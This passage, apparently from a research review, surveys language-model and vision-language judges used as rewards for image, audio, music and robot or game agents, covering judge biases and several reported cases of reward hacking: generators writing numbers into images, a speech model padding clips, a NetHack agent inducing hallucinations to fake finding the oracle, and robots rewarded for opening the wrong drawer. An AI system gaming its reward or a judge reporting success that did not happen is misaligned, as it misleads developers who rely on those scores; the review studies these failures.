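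In an early example, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black and colleagues, 2023) used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to judge whether a generator had drawn a requested number of animals. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals, and the writing raised LLaVA's score.

More recent generators produce less obvious errors. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours. Training on an object detector, or on a multimodal language model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. With every reward, including HPS and the detector combined, the pictures contained structural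 errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

These errors persist because the reward models rarely penalise them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with such errors and one without them. HPS scored the picture without them higher in 108 pairs, barely more than half. The multimodal language model did so in 39 pairs and gave equal scores in 149. ImageReward did best among the existing reward models, with 133 pairs correct.

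Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model from the inner layers of an image generator. They report that long optimisation can also add objects that don't belong in the picture or change its style. Their reward model scores a compressed version of each picture, so it may miss small flaws.

To detect reward hacking, Liu and colleagues tracked PickScore during training without using it as a reward. If the training score rose while PickScore fell, that would suggest the generator was exploiting errors in the training reward. Both scores rose over the experiment's 150 steps. But this method can't detect a preference that both reward models share. If developers trained a generator on HPS v3 and monitored PickScore, both scores would probably rise as the generated faces became more attractive.

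### Larger judges and penalties for artefacts

Larger reward models are one proposed remedy. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built judges with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters from vision-language models. The judge compares a new picture with a good reference picture for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability that it rates the new one as better. Human evaluators scored how well the generators followed prompts. Seedream 3.0's score rose from 74.1 before this training to 74.9 with the smallest judge and 84.8 with the largest. FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 67.0 to 70.7 and 73.6 with the same two judges.

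With large judges, the rewards still varied late in training, so the team concludes that these judges resist reward hacking. With small judges, the rewards converged early, which suggests that the generator had settled on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. The evidence is indirect, since pictures with varied scores can still contain errors that the judge overlooks. The main experiments also didn't test who appeared in the pictures.

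A larger judge makes fewer errors for the generator to exploit, but it can still have unwanted preferences. HPS v3, built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, predicted human choices best on average in Liu and colleagues' comparison of reward models, but its scores still correlated with attractiveness at 0.52. A judge that predicts human choices more accurately may also reproduce the biases in those choices more accurately.

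Hong and colleagues instead added a reward for pictures without structural errors. They asked a vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts and used the probability of "no" as the reward. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question on about 200 labelled pictures. The resulting judge was right for 161 of the 202 pairs, though this may overstate its accuracy if some of the same pictures were used to refine the question.

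Adding this reward made the generated pictures more realistic, as rated by GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger Janus-Pro model, training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, while training on HPS and the new reward together raised it to 0.66. The aesthetics rating was lower with the new reward than with HPS alone (0.58 against 0.65), partly because the colours were less vivid.

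Mao and colleagues kept updating the reward model during training. Whenever the generator's pictures scored higher on average than a set of good reference pictures, they retrained PickScore to tell the two apart, treating the reference pictures as better. The final pictures scored almost as high on the original PickScore as those from ordinary training (22.78 against 22.82), and human evaluators preferred the new pictures' image quality in 70% of comparisons. However, the reference pictures came from Qwen-Image, which produced stereotyped pictures of people in different occupations in Park and colleagues' tests. The method may therefore replace some of PickScore's preferences with Qwen-Image's.

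### Correcting the preference itself

Developers can also try to remove a known preference from the scores. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score $S$ according to the predicted attractiveness $A$ of the face:

$$\hat S = S + b_0A + b_1$$

The researchers chose $b_0$ and $b_1$ so that the new score would contain as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. For HPS v3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. But they didn't train a generator on the adjusted scores, and training could amplify even the small preference that remained.

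Another option is to change how people make the original choices. The weaker effect when participants judged image quality suggests that better instructions would help. ImageReward's annotators gave separate ratings before ranking the pictures, and the resulting reward model seems to have less preference for attractive faces. But ImageReward was also one of the two models that turned most Black people White in Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiments, so reducing one bias doesn't necessarily reduce another.

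Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the choices directly by making 2.94 million pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, of the same ethnicity and doing the same thing. In one dataset, they labelled the picture of the man as better in every pair, and in the other, the picture of the woman. They added the same ordinary preference data to both, trained a reward model on each, and used the reward models to train copies of the video generator. The share of men in the videos went from 90% to 98% with the reward model trained on labels favouring men, and to 65% with the one trained on labels favouring women. Since only the labels differed, this is good evidence that preferences in the labels can pass through a reward model into the videos.

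The team chose not to use a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing imbalance. Under the KL formula, however, a neutral reward would leave the imbalance unchanged. With $\beta=0.05$, a generator that draws 90% men would need a reward that favours women by about 0.11 to reach an even split. The same reward would make a balanced generator draw 90% women. A correction therefore has to match the generator's imbalance, and developers would have to adjust it as the proportions change during training.

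This is difficult because the reward models score one picture at a time, but balance is a property of a set of pictures. A generator that draws only male doctors is biased, even though no single picture of a male doctor is wrong. Developers can instead reward a whole set of pictures for its balance. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier training method that did this by including a reward for statistical parity between groups.

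## Language-model judges for speech, sound and music

An audio language model takes in sound and text and outputs text, so developers can use one to judge a sound generator, much as they use a vision-language model to judge an image generator. So far they have mostly used these judges to check whether a clip contains the right sounds and whether a voice sounds natural.

### From a question to a reward

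In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) gave the judge a clip and asked whether it contained the sound events described in the prompt. The score is the same normalised probability of "yes" that image judges give, so a clip scores 0.75 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2. This worked better than asking the judge to write out a rating. On PAM, a collection of clips, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's "yes" score had a correlation of 0.518 with human ratings of relevance, compared with 0.450 for its written ratings.

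In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this score as a training reward. They pretrained a generator on about 3.7 million captioned clips, then trained it for 1,000 steps of group-based reinforcement learning, with 24 clips per prompt and Qwen2.5-Omni as the judge. For comparison, they trained another copy with rewards from CLAP, a model that gives a sound and its caption similar vectors, as CLIP does for pictures. A newer model, Qwen3-Omni, computed the "yes" scores in the table, and an automatic predictor rated production quality.

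| Reward | "Yes" score | CLAP score | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.651 | 0.458 | 5.923 |
| CLAP | 0.711 | 0.479 | 6.063 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.737 | 0.476 | 6.064 |

Ten audio experts also preferred the result. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average rating rose from 3.44 to 3.86 for overall quality and from 3.37 to 3.83 for relevance, though they heard only a small sample of clips.

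The language model contributed less than these gains suggest. The CLAP reward alone produced 0.060 of the 0.086 rise in the "yes" score and nearly all of the rise in production quality. That leaves 0.026 to attribute to qualities that the language model can judge and CLAP can't. Li and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but both come from the Qwen family and may make some of the same mistakes.

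The judge's scores account for only about 27% of the variation in the human ratings, based on a correlation of 0.518. Their rank correlation with the ratings was 0.589. CLAP's figures were lower, at 0.472 and 0.477 respectively.

### The order of sounds, and when to whisper

Language-model judges have their clearest advantage when a prompt combines several sounds. One benchmark tests whether a model can tell "a dog barks before a car engine starts" from the reverse, or a laughing woman and a crying baby from a laughing baby and a crying woman. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the right captions for 67.0% of the cases about order and 44.2% of the cases about who makes which sound. Guessing would get roughly a quarter right. Ordinary versions of CLAP reached at most 21.5% and 37.1%. A version trained specifically for such cases matched Qwen on who makes which sound (44.3%) but scored lower on order (40.7%).

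Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, asked about presence and order separately. For a prompt with $N$ events, let $y_i$ be 1 if the judge hears event $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $C$ be the number of pairs of events that the judge hears in the right order and $D$ the number in the wrong order. For a strict sequence, the two scores are

$$s_{\text{exist}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad s_{\text{order}} = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

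Suppose the prompt asks for rain, then footsteps, then a door, and the clip has the door before the footsteps. All three events are present, so $s_{\text{exist}}$ is 1, but two of the three pairs are in order and one is reversed, so $s_{\text{order}}$ is 1/3. A clip had to score 1 on both to count as a winner, while the losers lacked an event or had the wrong order. The team trained the generator on the resulting pairs with DPO. After training, the generator included more of the requested events and ordered them correctly more often, without losing audio quality.

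People agreed with 89.8% of the judge's verdicts on presence and 93.5% of those on order. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got everything right on 89.1% of artificial sequences of two sounds, but on only 57.6% of those with four.

Rating expressiveness is closer to a value judgment than checking the presence or order of sounds in a clip, because whether a whisper is good depends on the script. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) compares simple rules with a reward learned from human preferences. Laughing while reading raises the error rate of automatic transcription by 0.79 percentage points, so a reward for accurate transcription penalises laughter. A reward for similarity to the speaker's usual voice scored the plain reading above the whispered one in 99.7% of pairs. The learned reward scored the whisper higher in 62.2% of pairs when the script called for one and in 10.6% when it didn't. For laughter,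 the figures were 64.4% and 27.1%.

### When only the rewarded score improves

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SCORE*, showed that choosing audio clips by one score may improve another only slightly. They generated several clips for each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, without training the generator. Choosing by CLAP raised the CLAP score by 10.8% but production quality by only 1.4%. Choosing by production quality raised that score by about 10% and CLAP by 3%, while an audio language model's "yes" score fell from 90.05% to 89.49%. That fall is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of harm.

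Their remedy was to put both rewards on the same scale before adding them. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each score's mean and standard deviation on the training data,

$$R = \alpha\,\frac{s_{\text{match}}-\mu_{\text{match}}}{\sigma_{\text{match}}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{s_{\text{quality}}-\mu_{\text{quality}}}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}}$$

With equal weights, and a search that also discarded poor candidates partway through generation, both scores rose by almost 11%.

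Training on a single score can do much more damage than selecting by it. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one speech generator on different automatic quality scores. They checked the results with a listening test and with UTMOS, a score none of the copies had trained on. The listeners' ratings in the table have margins of error of about 100 points.

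| Reward | Its own score, before and after | UTMOS | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.51 | 2098 |
| SCOREQ | −4.71 → −0.19 | 1.26 | 1675 |
| UTMOSv2 | 3.61 → 4.07 | 4.30 | 1915 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.68 → 4.82 | 4.48 | 2115 |
| Mixture | 0.60 → 0.69 | 4.56 | 2125 |

The copy trained on SCOREQ filled its clips with padding, and a penalty for moving away from the original generator didn't prevent this. Training on an equally weighted mixture of transcription accuracy, Distill-MOS and UTMOSv2 avoided this damage, but listeners didn't clearly prefer the resulting clips to the original generator's.

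These scores come from specialised predictors of human ratings, not from language models. Asonitis and colleagues also tested SpeechJudge, an audio language model fine-tuned to judge naturalness. On clean speech from four commercial systems, it picked the clip that most listeners preferred in only 45% of pairs. But when the researchers randomly split the 15 listeners for each pair into two halves, the halves agreed only 53% of the time. Listeners may share hardly any preferences for a judge to learn when the speech is this good.

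### A speech judge that gives reasons

In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) built a judge at Meta that explains its scores. People rated thousands of synthetic conversations for qualities such as intonation, pacing, expressiveness and overall human-likeness. Software measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel. GPT-4o then used these measurements and the human scores to write reasoning that led to those scores. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B learned to produce both the reasoning and the scores from the audio.

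On conversations from a different speech system, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.465, close to the 0.532 correlation between two groups of people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, scored 0.140 when given the audio clips and 0.193 when given the vowel measurements as text. Shen and colleagues conclude that such models fail mainly at detecting the relevant cues in audio, and less at reasoning about them.

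The team then used the judge to train a conversational speech model. Human raters found the trained model more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original more natural in 12%. This is good evidence that a preference can pass through a language model into generated speech. But the preference came from people, since GPT-4o only supplied reasons for scores they had already given. The judge also scores wording for qualities such as spontaneity and awareness of context, and AI agents supplied the labels for those scores. The published comparisons cover only tone, pacing, intonation and naturalness, so they don't show whether the agents' preferences about wording also transferred.

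### Cheerful voices and familiar accents

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six speech judges, including two Gemini models, for preferences they had not been asked to apply. The judges were tested on pairs of clips that differed in one controlled respect. The table shows how often the five judges that can compare clips chose the first of the two versions, with ties counted as half.

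| Comparison | Judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder, or original | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer wording, or concise wording with the same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy, or neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad, or neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

People also liked louder clips and disliked sad ones, so the judges' most distinctive preferences were for richer wording and cheerful delivery. Length alone doesn't explain the preference for richer wording, because the concise clip didn't win when the researchers padded it with silence or played it twice. The human results come from only 60 pairs of clips. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the property that had changed the verdict, so a developer reading them would probably miss the problem.

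The evidence on accents comes mostly from older quality predictors. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) reports that UTMOS gave lower naturalness scores to less proficient Japanese speakers of English, although every clip was a recording of a real person. Less proficient speakers may also hesitate more, so accent might not be the only cause.

Such a preference could enter through the human ratings that train these predictors. For *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) had 25 people, 19 of them American, rate recordings and synthetic speech in ten English accents. Listeners gave speech in their own accent an average of 3.62 for naturalness and speech in other accents 3.49. For recordings of real speakers alone, the gap was about the same size but not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that the generators,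 trained mainly on American English, produced better American speech. A judge trained on these ratings could learn to favour American accents whether the gap came from listeners' preferences or from better synthesis.

Average ratings may also reflect men's standards more than women's. In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that listeners of both sexes rated female speakers about 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. A predictor trained on everyone's average ratings had a larger squared error on female listeners' ratings (0.430) than on male listeners' (0.372). The researchers take this as a sign that the averages reflect male standards, but women's ratings were also more spread out, which would make them harder to predict anyway.

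Audio language models react to accents in other tasks. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that speakers with Eastern European accents got the least helpful answers, though the tone was equally polite. *VIBE* (2026) found accent bias in two collections of recordings, and largely the same models were the most biased in both. These experiments tested how models answer a speaker, which may differ from how they would score one.

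Developers can also reward an accent on purpose. *TokAN* (2026) describes a system that converts foreign-accented English into native-sounding speech. With WER for the share of words that a transcription program gets wrong, its reward is

$$r = (1-\mathrm{WER}) + 0.5\,P(\text{accent is US or England})$$

A clear Scottish or Indian voice therefore scores lower than an equally clear American one. The developers wrote this preference into the formula, so it does not come from a language model's values.

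### Pop, jazz and the missing traditions

SongEval, a widely used reward model for music, learned from human ratings of generated songs, in which 1,131 pop songs averaged 3.50 and 67 jazz pieces averaged 2.44. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, tested it on real recordings with equal numbers from each genre. Pop still averaged around 3.5 on one collection, and jazz stayed below 2.5. In pairs of one pop and one classical piece, people chose the pop piece 67.5% of the time and SongEval chose it 80.7% of the time. The raters may have been right that the generated jazz was worse, in which case SongEval would have learned to mark down jazz in general, including good jazz.

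Non-Western music may be judged even less accurately. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) cites a count that found only 5.7% of the music in published datasets came from non-Western genres, and warns that metrics designed around Western styles may misjudge other music. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) offers a large collection of generated music from traditions around the world that researchers could use to look for such biases in generators.

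### Harm, and consent to imitate a voice

None of these rewards accounts for harm, or for the consent of a person whose voice the generator imitates. The overview of speech rewards in *EmphTTS* (2026) covers intelligibility, speaker identity, emotional expression and naturalness. A reward for matching a speaker's identity is highest for a perfect imitation, whether or not the speaker agreed to it. *DDPO-VC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to disguise who is speaking, which protects privacy but doesn't involve a judgment about consent either.

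The gap may partly reflect how young the field is. For *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) screened about 500 papers from a March 2025 search and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Developers may also deal with consent elsewhere, for example by checking who uploads a voice sample.

Harm would be fairly easy to add as a criterion for speech, because a judge can read the script and recognise a threat or a fraudulent request for money. Consent is harder because a judge given only the audio cannot distinguish an actor's licensed voice from a stolen one, so developers would also need to supply a record of the speaker's permission.

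### From the judge to the generator

The studies of accents, sexes and musical genres tested only the judges, not generators trained with them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a generator trained on SongEval may imitate high-scoring genres, but they didn't train one. Training amplified small preferences in image generators, which makes this plausible, but those results can't establish how large the effect would be in sound.

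Most of what is needed to test whether a judge's bias reaches a music generator already exists. Zhang and colleagues retrained SongEval with a loss that evens out its errors across genres, which raised its agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 71.5%. Researchers could train one copy of a generator on the original SongEval and another on the retrained version, using prompts that name no genre, such as "music for a quiet evening". If the first copy produced more pop than the second, the judge's preference would have reached the generator. A copy trained on neither would show the starting mix of genres. Because the retraining removed only part of the bias, finding no difference wouldn't rule out transfer.

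A test for accents would need a generator that is free to choose its voice. Asonitis and colleagues fixed the voice in their experiments to keep the speaker's identity from drifting, which also kept the accent from drifting. Researchers could instead train one copy of a free-voiced generator on a judge that favours American accents, and another on the same judge with its scores corrected for accent. Listeners from several countries could then identify the accents and rate the naturalness of each one separately. A second set of prompts should ask for particular accents, because a generator might still produce a Scottish voice on request but make it sound less Scottish than before.

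## Language-model rewards for agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can also train agents to play games or move simple robots, and many of these agents start with no knowledge of language. If a language model supplies the numerical reward, it can influence such an agent only through that reward.

Judging an agent is also harder for a language model than judging a picture. The model sees all of a picture, but an agent may take thousands of steps, and the model usually gets only a short description or a few camera images of them.

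### Preferences about messages in a game

In NetHack, the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects treasure. The game shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) turned a language model's preferences about these messages into a reward.

They first asked Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, to compare messages from recorded games and pick the one that suggested more progress, or neither. They then trained a small reward model on 500,000 pairs with the usual loss for preferences. When Llama picked neither message, training pulled the two scores together. Finally, an agent learned to play by maximising a weighted sum of this reward and the game's own. For a message $m$ with score $r_\phi(m)$, the language-model part was

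$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon]\;r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{3}}$$

where $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, so a second appearance earns an eighth of the first. Without this count, the agent got stuck trying to use objects that its controls didn't allow it to use.

The threshold $\epsilon$ was the median score, so the lower half of the messages received no reward. This reduced noise from Llama's mistakes, but it also removed Llama's most negative judgments. Messages about kicking a kitten were among the lowest-ranked, but they received the same zero reward as a mildly dull message.

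An agent trained only on the language-model reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It killed more monsters and survived longer. Some tasks reward the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the game's reward alone never succeeded at these, while Motif's agents made clear progress. This is probably because the reward from Llama was higher for events that tend to lead to further progress, such as finding a hidden door, so the agent didn't have to discover their usefulness by chance.

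The closest thing to a moral test was whether agents killed the player's pet, which raises the score. Agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time, while agents trained only on Motif's reward killed it 33.4% of the time, give or take 25 points. The lower rate may reflect Llama's preference against hurting pets, but these agents also were not rewarded for raising the score. The team trained another agent that received the same reward for every message, and its rate of pet killing would help separate the two explanations.

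### Changing the prompt, and a hallucinated oracle

Klissarov and colleagues could change the agent's behaviour by adding a sentence to Llama's prompt and retraining. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about the game, asking Llama to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold, asking for combat led to 150% more kills, and asking for descent led to 17% more descents. The combat prompt also made the reward model favour attacks on the pet, which it had ranked near the bottom under the default prompt, so Llama's apparent concern for the pet depended on the prompt.

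Another task rewards the agent for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards combined, Motif's agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster, without attacking it, until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle. The game checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it counted the task as complete.

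The team calls this *misalignment by composition*, because combining two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour led to cheating. However, agents trained only on the game's reward made no meaningful progress on this task, so they had little chance to cheat. The game's check was already flawed, and the language-model reward gave the agent the survival skills to exploit the flaw. When the researchers reworded Llama's prompt without changing its meaning much, the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

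### Comparing a camera image with a sentence

A game that describes its own events is unusual. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) worked from images instead. They wrote a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and at each step CLIP turned the sentence and an image of the simulated robot into vectors of length 1, $g$ and $s$. The reward was their cosine similarity, $s\cdot g$. An optional refinement adds the vector $b$ of a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and partly projects the image onto the line $L$ through $b$ and $g$:

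$$R = 1-\tfrac12\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\rVert^2$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the plain similarity again. Larger values remove more of the image content that is unrelated to the difference between the two sentences, such as the background.

With plain similarity as the reward, the humanoid learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, each with a success rate of 100%. A run counted as a success if one of the researchers judged that the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time. The success rate was 64% for hands on hips and zero for crossed arms and standing on one leg. More realistic textures raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% with the simulator's original look to 91%, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

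The robot learned to kneel in every run when the largest of four CLIP models supplied the rewards, and in no run with the three smaller models. Yet the agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels improved smoothly with size, so measuring that agreement wouldn't have shown how large a model was needed. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the same work, adds that small CLIP models led to behaviour that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared with larger models.

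A pose is easy to express as a similarity because one image can show all of it, but a prohibition is much harder. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took recordings of agents that had followed an instruction and put "do not" in front of the instruction. The similarity between the recording and the instruction stayed high, although the behaviour now violated the instruction. The similarity also didn't depend on the order of the steps, so an agent told to turn off a machine and then repair it might be rewarded for repairing it while it was running.

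Agents trained on language-model rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. Huang and colleagues found that rewarding behaviour that didn't follow the instruction (a false positive) did more harm than failing to reward behaviour that did (a false negative). False negatives slow learning, but they don't reinforce the wrong behaviour as false positives do.

### Rewards written as code

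A language model can also write the reward as a program before training starts. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) distinguishes programs that give sparse rewards from those that give dense ones. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, a sparse program might give a reward of 1 when the cup is on the shelf, while a dense one might also give a small reward whenever the gripper gets closer to the cup. In Eureka, a system from 2023, the language model writes several candidate programs, a simulator trains an agent with each of them, and the model uses the results to write better versions.

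*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these methods need information, such as the exact positions of objects, that a simulator has but a real robot often doesn't.

People can read reward code, so an engineer can check whether it subtracts anything for hitting a person. But a program that rewards a robot arm only for where it puts a cup gives the same reward whether or not the arm hits someone on the way. The language model's disapproval of hitting people affects the agent only if the model includes a penalty for it in the code and the simulator records collisions with people.

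### False positives on real robots

For real robots, researchers now use vision-language models to score a video of each attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared 22 of these models on 2,831 recordings, scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The best general model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind built for robotics, by 0.91. They then trained a robot arm on two tasks with different sources of reward. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials.

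| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In one attempt to open a drawer, the robot's gripper slipped off to the side and the drawer stayed closed, but Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have described how a robot usually opens a drawer instead of what happened in the video.

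The order of the frames may encourage this kind of error. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* that models shown a video in order tended to report steady progress however badly the robot did. Keeping the first frame in place and shuffling the rest produced much better estimates. A stricter threshold for success can also help. *VLAW* (2026) describes a judge that accepted too many failed attempts when it answered yes or no. Counting an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced false positives in a check on 40 attempts.

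Scores also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instruction for each recording without changing the meaning, for example by describing the desired result instead of the action. With this kind of rewording, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in 60.7% of cases. The figure was 16.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for the smaller version of RoboReward. Training on robot videos therefore seems to help more than general ability does.

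Even specialised judges reward robots for handling the wrong object. Liang and colleagues trained a robot policy that already contained a language model, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with their judge, Robometer, but only to 55% with another judge, RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong thing. To avoid this error, Liang and colleagues had paired videos with instructions for a different task and trained Robometer to score those pairs as zero progress.

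That training was not enough. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer in simulation to train robot policies to open the middle of several drawers. They trained other copies on the simulator's record of whether that drawer was open. They also ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per row of the table. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that opened the right drawer, then the percentage that failed and opened the wrong one.

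| Reward | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2 / 14.1 | 10.8 / 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 / 25.0 | 17.5 / 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 / 15.7 | 20.0 / 10.0 |
| Robometer, other objects put back | 31.3 / 16.0 | 18.3 / 10.8 |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would think that training with Robometer had worked. Testing Robometer beforehand would also have been reassuring, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little. Robometer scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

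Luo and colleagues explain the result with the KL formula that describes how training exaggerates a judge's preferences. Let $p(c)$ be the share of attempts with outcome $c$, and $\beta$ the price of moving away from the original policy. When training has only just begun to change the policy,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

so an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes therefore became more common, even though Robometer slightly preferred success. The rule needs only attempts from the untrained policy, and it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of the team's studies. The team made seven of those predictions before training.

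The same reasoning should apply to harm. Suppose a robot fetches a cup but burns someone on the way. If the judge scores this much higher than the average clumsy attempt, training will make such behavior more common, even if the judge scores a safe delivery higher still.

### Agents trained on moral feedback

Few experiments have tried to teach agents values instead of skills, and most use very simple worlds. An early one, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), used text adventure games. A language model fine-tuned on everyday moral judgments received each possible action as a sentence beginning with "I" and scored how immoral it was. A fixed threshold turned the score into a yes-or-no judgment. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) includes a later agent of this kind as a baseline. During training, predicted harm lowers the agent's estimate of an action's future reward.

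*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024) used a language model to reward agents in three small grid worlds with side effects to avoid or bring about. The agents learned to take different paths depending on the context. But the researchers had decided in advance what touching each object would do, so the agents never faced an uncertain harm.

The most informative of these experiments is also small. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, Whittingham trained a simulated household robot to reach a piece of fruit on a 14-by-12 grid, with a cat roughly in between. If the robot moved over the cat, the cat died and left a bloodstain. GPT-4o-mini received the images from 10,000 games, along with a prompt that didn't mention the cat, and answered whether the robot's actions aligned with human values.

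GPT-4o-mini approved of 188 of the 6,240 games in which the cat died, often because it took the blood for a spill, and objected to only 12 of the 3,760 in which the cat lived. The labels cost $20. Training took about a million games, so asking GPT-4o-mini about each one would have cost thousands of dollars. Whittingham therefore trained a small reward model, which matched GPT-4o-mini's verdict in 97.6% of test games. If $f$ is this model's estimated probability of approval and the robot reaches the fruit at step $t$ of at most 100, the reward is

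$$r = \mathbb{1}[f>0.5]\left(1-c\,\frac{t}{100}\right)$$

where $c$ sets the penalty for slowness. A robot that avoided the cat but ran out of time got a small reward. Because the verdict multiplies everything else, speed can't make up for a dead cat, whereas in VisionPrefer's average a beautiful picture could make up for being harmful.

| Agent | Cat survives | Robot reaches the fruit | Average steps |
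|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for the fruit | 37.6% | 99.0% | 11.5 |
| First round of feedback | 93.6% | 89.9% | 20.7 |
| Second round of feedback | 96.9% | 94.1% | 17.2 |

This is good evidence of transfer. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed how the robot behaved in new games, and the robot still did its job, so it didn't protect the cat merely by standing still. Nobody had told GPT-4o-mini to protect the cat, so the verdicts came from the model itself rather than from a written scale.

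But the robot may have learned something much narrower than concern for animals. Its input was a simplified map with separate layers for the robot, the fruit, the cat and the tiles the robot could enter. The cat was just a mark in one of these layers, and no layer could show a dog or a child. The method was also sensitive to wording. When Whittingham asked whether the actions "violate" human values instead of whether they "align" with them, GPT-4o-mini flagged almost every action.

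### What the description leaves out

All of these rewards depend on some description $d(h)$ of the agent's history $h$, whether it is a message, a few images or a list of positions. The reward is then $R(h)=r(d(h))$, which means that

$$d(h_1)=d(h_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad R(h_1)=R(h_2)$$

If a harmful and a harmless course of action have the same description, a language model judging them can't reward one over the other, whatever its values. The agent will tend to learn whichever is easier or quicker, and avoiding harm often takes longer. Whittingham's robot, for example, needed about six more steps on average after it learned to spare the cat.

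Motif's reward model took only the message as input, so if the pet died without a message, the reward would stay the same. A message can also be misleading without context. The lowest-ranked messages included "Everything looks SO boring now", which NetHack shows when a hallucination wears off. That is usually good for the player, but the message alone reads like a complaint.

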